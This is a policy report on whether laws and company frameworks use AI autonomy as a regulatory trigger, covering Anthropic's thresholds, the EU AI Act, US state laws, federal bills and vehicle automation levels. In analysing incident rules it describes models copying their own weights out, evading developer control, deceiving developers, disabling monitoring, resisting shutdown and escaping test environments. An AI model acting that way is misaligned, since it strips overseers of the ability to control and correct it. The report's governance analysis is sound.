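Anthropic redefined its threshold as its models got close to it. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of its policy followed two weeks later. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level work, although Anthropic concedes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

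The duty attached to the old threshold partly survived. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain what misalignment risks the model posed and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic was already writing such reports voluntarily for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it continues them under the new misalignment category. This makes it harder to argue that the company moved the threshold simply to avoid work. But nobody outside the company can now check whether a model has passed the entry-level threshold and hold Anthropic to a fixed response.

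The doubling threshold changed too. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic usefully clarified in April that it meant progress. By July, the baseline also included the fastest rate the company had sustained without much help from AI, and a higher baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose capability had risen by 10 points a year over the long run but by 15 in the best period without much AI help. The July wording would require 30 points a year, instead of the 20 needed to double the long-run rate.

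Tests also became less informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of AI research had saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show further improvement. The company then had to rely more on trends, staff surveys and forecasts. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

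*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about self-certification, noting that the GPT-5.5 system card named outside evaluators for biology, hacking and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines what would make an AI research scientist "superhuman".

A company that waits for clear benchmark results may act too late, because scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. The November decision avoided that delay by relying on judgment, but it depended on forecasts that outsiders can't examine, because Anthropic redacted its predictions for future models from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's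 work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable argument against full publication, but it doesn't apply to showing a regulator the forecasts in confidence.

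## What role does autonomy play in the EU's systemic-risk rules?

The EU's AI Act also refers to autonomy and, unlike the companies' frameworks, is binding. The European Commission considers a model's "level of autonomy", among other factors, when it decides whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. But the Act sets no threshold for autonomy. For nearly every model, training compute determines whether the systemic-risk rules apply, and autonomy matters only afterwards, when the developer assesses the risks.

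### Two routes into the rules

Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if appropriate technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts.

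The rules use training compute only as evidence of a model's capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its provider can contest that presumption.

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises whenever a better model appears, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it. A model that led the field in 2024 can stay subject to the systemic-risk rules because of its training compute long after it has stopped meeting the definition, unless its provider objects.

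The literal text of Article 51 contains a capability trigger. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and benchmarks showed that it matched the best models in the world, the model would have high-impact capabilities even without the presumption, and the company would have to notify the European Commission. But in its published answers, the Commission says it doesn't expect providers to notify it of a model below 10^25 operations, or to comply with the safety and security duties, unless it has designated the model.

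This spares small developers the cost of testing their models to find out whether the law applies. It also leaves the Commission or its panel to find the model, because the developer has little reason to come forward. Open-source models below the threshold may be harder to spot, since their providers needn't keep technical documentation for the authorities. However, anyone can download and test these models.

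### Where the Act mentions autonomy

Annex XIII, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the Commission's seven criteria for designating a model: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered users. Autonomy comes under capability evaluations, which include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to".

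Reach is the only criterion in the Annex with a number attached. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The Annex gives no unit, test or threshold for autonomy. It also doesn't define "level", which could refer to a time horizon in hours, the five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe, or something else, or "scalability", which might mean the number of copies that can work at once.

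The Annex lists autonomy among evaluations of the model, so autonomy there probably means autonomous capability. The reference to tools is closer to granted autonomy, since a model has no tools until someone builds a system around it. If a provider argued that it supplied the model without tools, the Commission could reply that customers will connect their own, and the Annex does not settle which argument is right.

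The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", which suggests that it could designate a model as posing systemic risk largely because the model can act alone, even if its compute and user numbers were unremarkable. A high level of autonomy is not necessarily enough by itself, however, because Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. The Commission also describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

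A company whose model was trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and has a 12-hour time horizon couldn't tell from this whether to expect a designation. That uncertainty would be a serious defect if the duties began automatically, but it matters less here because the company has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission designates its model. The Commission would have to explain its decision and, as the university's dispute over its electron microscope suggests, hear the company first.

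Distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output, are the most obvious candidates for designation. A provider must count the operations it used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public, but not those used to train the larger model that produced the data. A small model could therefore gain much of a larger one's ability to work alone while staying well below the compute threshold, and only designation would bring it under the systemic-risk rules.

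The Commission can't designate every autonomous model as a systemic risk, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible in both directions. A model that could break into computers for days without help, but do little else, would probably not count as general-purpose.

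### From notification to reassessment

*Article 52*, as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or the provider learns that it will. Because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run, the notification may arrive months before anyone can test what the model does on its own.

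The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks. The European Commission cites, as an example, evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. A short time horizon might be part of that evidence. This gives developers an incentive to score low, since testing an agent with a poor scaffold would strengthen their argument. Article 52 offers some protection by making the provider prove its case, and the Commission must reject arguments without enough support. A provider that had no test results at the time of notification can submit them later.

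A provider generally can't use safeguards to argue that its model presents no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, safeguards can make a systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents it, so an exemption depends on the model's capability without them. A company therefore couldn't get an exemption by making its agent ask for approval before each action. Similarly, under the draft guidelines, adding a human doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

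The table compares the usual route with designation.

| | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Commission designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, alone or after a panel alert |
| Role of autonomy | None at first, but a low level may support a request for an exemption | One of several criteria, and possibly the decisive one |
| When the duties begin | When the model crosses the threshold | After the designation |
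| How a provider can get out | Show that the model doesn't present systemic risks | Ask for a reassessment after at least six months, with new reasons |

If the Commission accepts a provider's argument, the duties for that model end from then on, but the Commission can set conditions for reopening the question. It would have good reason to do so for autonomy, because it treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A provider might win an exemption because its model was bad at long tasks, then train it to be much better at them without it counting as a new model. A sensible condition would require the provider to report any large rise in the model's time horizon.

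The same rule can postpone the duties. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that this grace period may apply to a new release that comes from an older pre-training run. A company could therefore release a far more autonomous version in late 2026 and not have to comply until August 2027.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Progress in other models might count as such a reason. The longest time horizon grows about 1.9-fold in six months at METR's long-run rate, and about 4.2-fold at the rate since 2024. A model that matched the longest horizon when it was designated might therefore have only a quarter to a half of the leading horizon by the time its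 provider could apply.

The provider could then argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones, even though the model could still do everything that had worried the Commission six months earlier. Under Article 52, the Commission only has to take the provider's request into account, not grant it, and may consider whether the model still presents systemic risks under all the criteria in the Annex.

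### Could the Commission add a number?

The Commission can change parts of these rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators as technology develops. Article 52 lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could, for example, define "level of autonomy" as a system's 50 percent time horizon on a suite of tasks it has approved.

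This would be much quicker than passing a new law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, restates that a delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission holds the power until August 2029, after which it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

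Recital 111 shows that legislators expected changes. It describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability when the Act came into force. Under the recital, the threshold should keep up with improvements in algorithms and hardware, and any new measure should strongly predict a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. METR's time horizon would probably predict capability well, but generality and risk less well, because its tasks are mostly technical and no number of hours is known to mark a jump in danger.

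A time horizon would be easier to defend legally if it informed the Commission's decisions than if it were an automatic trigger. Delegated acts can change only non-essential parts of a law, and Article 51 mentions amending the existing thresholds and supplementing benchmarks, but not adding a new presumption. A company subject to an automatic eight-hour rule could argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers, as three cities did over the allowances for car emissions. If the Commission instead defined how to measure autonomy in Annex XIII, perhaps with capability scores like those in research for its Joint Research Centre, it would still decide on each model individually.

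The 2026 amendments left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged, and they mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

### Autonomy once a model is covered

Autonomy has a clearer role once a model is classified as a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The European Commission says that managing these risks includes considering the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

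For details, the Commission refers providers to the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts. The Commission cites one of the chapter's measures and passages in three of its appendices as putting these considerations into practice. Providers may comply another way if they can show that it is adequate, but most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

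At this stage, a high autonomy score may change what a provider has to assess and which safeguards it needs, but it doesn't affect whether the rules apply, so the results can look backwards. Suppose one company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model with a time horizon of half an hour, and another uses 6 × 10^24 to train a model with a horizon of eight hours. The first company must consider autonomy in its risk management, but the second, despite having the stronger agent, has no such duty under these rules unless the Commission designates its model.

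The duty to report serious incidents has the same gap, because it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission considers that serious incidents include cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. The duty therefore depends on autonomous conduct and requires no benchmark score. But if the eight-hour model copied itself to an outside server, its developer wouldn't have to report that under this part of the Act.

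Following the Code gives a provider less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard officially recognised in EU law. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect.

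The Code may also become outdated quickly. The Commission plans to consider formal updates at least every two years, and in two years the leading time horizon would grow about 13-fold at METR's long-run rate. If large-scale, irreversible harm were imminent, the Commission would consider faster guidance or a rapid update, which the signatories would have to agree to.

### What had happened by December 2026

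The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to start with technical discussions.

The office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. None of these requests was a designation,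 because a request for information doesn't classify a model.

There appear to be no public reports of the Commission designating a model below 10^25, or of the scientific panel issuing a qualified alert. The panel is still new. The Commission appointed its 60 members for two-year terms, and their work includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Members first met in person at the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

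On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and its provider must now assess "systemic risks". National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission acted under that separate law, which sets stricter rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The designation did not depend on how well the underlying model can act alone.

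*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had autonomously hacked outside organisations. The incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

The companies could argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that aren't yet on the market. The Commission could reply that the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, and that providers must notify it of some models before training has finished. It could also argue that an unreleased version may legally belong to a model already on the market, because the Commission counts all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. This second argument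 would fail for a model from an entirely new training run, which is also where a developer is most likely to be surprised by what its agents can do.

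## Do US state laws and federal bills use autonomy as a trigger?

The main US laws and bills on frontier AI, like the EU's AI Act, use training compute to decide which models they cover, and most add a test of the developer's revenue or spending. Autonomy appears later, in the definitions of a catastrophic risk or a reportable incident. No state has passed a frontier AI law whose duties begin when a model reaches a stated level of autonomous capability, though one bill in Congress would let a federal agency write such a rule.

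California enacted the first state frontier AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed that December with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which it has since amended. Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). All three laws use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

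The two most relevant bills in Congress, both in the House, are the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The table compares them with the state laws, an older Senate bill and a presidential order.

| Instrument | Gateway | Autonomy language | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million a year | Harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight; evading control; loss of control that injures someone | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | In force |
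| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Enforcement starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to New York, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Similar to the states, but loss of control counts without an injury | Framework, audits and incident reports; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Pending; one sponsor is rewriting it |
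| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of compute and at least $500 million in revenue from the system | "Loss-of-control scenario", outside testing | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | In committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Loss of control as a danger to test for | Federal testing before release | Pending |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Developers volunteer | None as a trigger; the benchmarking concerns cyber ability | None | In force |

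### How the states choose whom to cover

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. Anyone who has started training such a model counts as a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

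The California and New York laws start by defining an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but the phrase sets no minimum, so it excludes no systems.

The first version of New York's law would have covered more models. According to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation clause was in effect a second, lower compute threshold, because $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, one-fourteenth of the main threshold, at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed.

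The amended law has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments bring the law closer to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

An autonomy trigger might help most with developers that the revenue test misses. Suppose a laboratory with rich backers spends $3 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for AI research. It sells nothing and has no large affiliates. Under all three laws it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use. Because it hasn't released the model, it wouldn't have to publish a report on it either. Its main duty would be to report incidents. An autonomy trigger could cover the laboratory regardless of its revenue, provided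 somebody tested the model.

### Autonomy as part of a catastrophe

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

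The second and third possibilities describe autonomous conduct, and the second also depends on granted autonomy, because people provide oversight. Neither refers to a test score. A developer that measured a 30-hour time horizon on hacking tasks would have good reason to consider an autonomous cyberattack foreseeable, but the score would only be evidence of the risk, and the developer could still argue that its safeguards made the risk immaterial.

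The oversight condition can determine whether a very costly attack counts. The states' list of weapons doesn't include cyber weapons. A $2 billion cyberattack meets the second condition if a model runs it alone, but not if criminals direct the model step by step, because people supervised it. The FRONTIER Act narrows this difference by adding cyber weapons to the list, as long as the model's help isn't publicly available.

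None of these texts defines "meaningful". A person who approves each of an agent's actions with one click, without reading them, is technically intervening. A prosecutor could reasonably call that oversight meaningless, while the developer could cite thousands of recorded approvals. If an agent evades control, a court wouldn't have to decide whether oversight was meaningful, but it might have to decide whose control matters when the developer and the user want different things.

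The damage threshold is also very high for the repeated small harms that agents make easier. If an agent working alone defrauded 1,000 pensioners of $50,000 each, the $50 million total would be one-twentieth of the $1 billion required. Even with 20,000 victims, the company could argue that the frauds were separate incidents.

### When a company's own threshold becomes law

Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

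US law comes closest to an autonomy trigger where it requires companies to follow their own published frameworks. If a company's framework requires stronger security once a model can replicate itself, and the company ignores that requirement, it may have broken the law. But the company chooses which ability triggers the requirement, how to test for it and how to respond. It can also change all three if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to hold back unsafe models, which shows how much a company might change this way.

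While SB 53 was still a bill, a California State Assembly committee proposed amendments that would have required developers to disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds. The enacted law instead requires summaries of developers' risk assessments and their results. These summaries may reveal the same information, but readers have to infer from them whether a model crossed a threshold.

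Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit by an outsider with no financial interest in the developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to do so. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. An audit could therefore catch a developer that skipped its autonomy test, but the law gives the auditor no minimum standard for that test.

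### What has to go wrong before a report is due

State incident rules apply only after an incident, usually one in which someone has been hurt. Loss of control and the theft or unauthorised copying of a model's weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement in both cases.

If a frontier model copied its weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report it within 72 hours. The state laws would require a report only if another part of the definition applied. The most likely part is a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

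If the model took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, none of the four texts would require a report, however autonomously it acted. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that these risks may require another law.

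The deception clause excludes only behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. If a tester instructs a model to hide its actions and it does so, there is nothing to report. But a model disabling its monitoring during an ordinary programming test could still be a reportable incident if it showed enough extra risk. In this one respect, a test can create a duty under state law.

### Thresholds that can only rise

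The FRONTIER Act's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers, all limited to developers with a model above 10^26 operations:

| Tier | Money test over the past 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Model reports, incident reports |
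| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This limit makes it harder to follow the bill's instruction to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk while taking better algorithms and hardware into account. By the first review of the thresholds, due within two years, developers might be able to build equally dangerous models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary would have no power to cover them. The bill also doesn't let the Under Secretary add an autonomy criterion.

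Measured autonomy could matter much more once a developer is covered. The outside assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would have to submit their benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary to get a licence, and would lose it if new technology made those methods obsolete. An approved method could therefore include a time horizon or a replication test that the statute doesn't mention. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how developers identify their risk thresholds.

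Section 8 contains the bill's strongest power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order in an expedited hearing.

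The bill would not require an incident to happen first, so an evaluation showing that a model could break into power stations unaided might be the main evidence for stopping the model. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. Since a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of harm, a lawyer could argue that nearly any such risk is already present. That reading would give the Secretary far more discretion than the word "imminent" suggests.

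### A shutdown bill that excludes tests

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers systems developed with more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices, if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As with California's failed SB 1047, falling prices would raise the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold every year. The bill's definition of an AI system includes tools that operate "autonomously" using AI, but it also includes AI by itself, so a system needn't be autonomous to qualify.

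A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system, cut off users and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Covered incidents include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an ability or action from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill's examples are altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

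This definition of losing control is fuller than those in the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, and most of it requires no injury. But a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a test result alone can't qualify. If a model resisted shutdown and copied its weights in every laboratory trial, the company would have no incident to report under the bill. The department couldn't issue an emergency order either, because it must first determine that a covered incident has occurred.

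A sensible reason for the exclusion is that testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded would have an incentive to test less. But the government may then learn nothing from a test until the model does the same thing to a customer. A separate, confidential duty to report serious test results would address this better than treating a test as an emergency.

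The exclusion is also unclear when an agent escapes from a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover a case like the Hugging Face breach. That breach prompted the bill, but it began in an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped. The company could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term it does not define.

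Measured autonomy could also matter under two other provisions. The department must consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities, when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, and a test could supply that evidence. The department must also update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account the systems' capabilities, how companies deploy them and who can get their weights.

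The department could therefore add an autonomy criterion, for example by covering any system with a time horizon above 16 hours on an approved set of tasks. A developer might object that "update" allows a new number but not a new kind of test, although the instruction to consider capabilities would support the department. The 90-day deadline for finishing the rule is probably the larger obstacle, because the department would be tempted to keep the dollar amounts already in the bill.

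### Federal testing before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would use training compute as its trigger. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The programme would examine dangers including loss of control.

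A newer House bill would give test results more direct consequences. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Before release, the National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine certain foundation models for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before they could deploy. A long time horizon might matter when assessing cyber threats, but the ability to work alone isn't a separate ground for review in MeriTalk's account.

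President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation, including benchmarking of models' cyber abilities. According to MeriTalk, agencies must develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. An alarming benchmark result would create no new duty for the developer under the order.

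### What lapses in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. The state laws and the executive order don't depend on the congressional calendar, though a president can revoke an executive order at any time.

A major bill looked unlikely to pass before then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the Democrats took over the House, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lieu also wanted his bill passed before January. He was well placed to try again if it failed, since House Democrats had just elected him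 to their fourth-highest post.

Trahan may reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a rather different form, possibly without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had published a summary on 19 November but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

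The original bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, so no state could try an autonomy trigger for those duties. The new version, according to her summary, would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Even then, a state that replaced its compute threshold with an autonomy threshold might be sued, because its law would cover some models the federal law missed and exempt others the federal law covered. Keeping the compute threshold and adding an autonomy trigger would be legally safer.

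### Is this a sensible place for autonomy?

California's SB 53 lists criteria that summarize well the case for using training compute as the trigger. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must aim for definitions that let a developer find out before training whether the law will apply, that are simple to use, and that outsiders can verify. An autonomy threshold fails to give developers that advance notice and does badly on simplicity. It may do better on verification, if outsiders have enough access to rerun the test.

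The design also suits the states' fairly light duties, because applying them to some harmless models does little damage. Once a developer is covered, the definitions of harm can cover harm from abilities that no legislator foresaw. Courts are also familiar with murder and theft, but not with time horizons.

Other states have considered similar laws. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the Trump administration opposed it.

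The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has instead called for a capability-based definition maintained by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This would put a public body in charge of the tests and let the definition change as models outgrew the tests. But someone would still have to choose which models to test, so the proposal is more convincing as a way to set covered developers' duties than as a way to identify which developers are covered.

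Another criticism is that the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control in a proposed federal framework. It warns that Congress could displace state laws immediately and then spend years developing the tests meant to replace them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected similarly to the Great American AI Act, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from. He considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

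The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). At a debate, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, said of such a freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At METR's long-run growth rate, the leading time horizon would grow about 48-fold in three years.

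The lack of metrics is a stronger objection to an automatic threshold than to a disclosure rule. Trahan's planned rules on recursive self-improvement could require a company to show an auditor how much of its research is done by AI, how it measures the effect and what it expects next. Congress wouldn't have to decide what counts as doubling the pace of progress, which Anthropic struggled to establish even with full access to its own data.

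## What do the automation levels in vehicle law teach?

No US state bases an AI developer's duties on how autonomous its model is, but California does something similar for cars. Its rules, like those of several countries, treat vehicles that need a human driver differently from vehicles that don't. The best-known way to tell them apart is a set of six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. These levels don't measure what a vehicle can do, even though they look like a template for an autonomy trigger.

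### Two questions, six levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination. Its levels depend mainly on who performs this task while a feature is on, and who takes over if the system fails or reaches conditions it wasn't designed for.

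| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person who must stay ready | Stated conditions |
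| 4: High | System | System | System | Stated conditions |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

A Level 2 car can steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver because she has to watch the road. At Level 3 she can stop watching, as long as she takes over when the car alerts her to. A Level 4 car must be able to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights.

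The stated conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and area, make up the feature's "operational design domain" and matter as much as its level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather needs far more advanced technology. SAE International therefore warns against reading the levels as a ranking. A law that treated them as a danger score would rate the airport shuttle as more dangerous than a Level 3 car in traffic.

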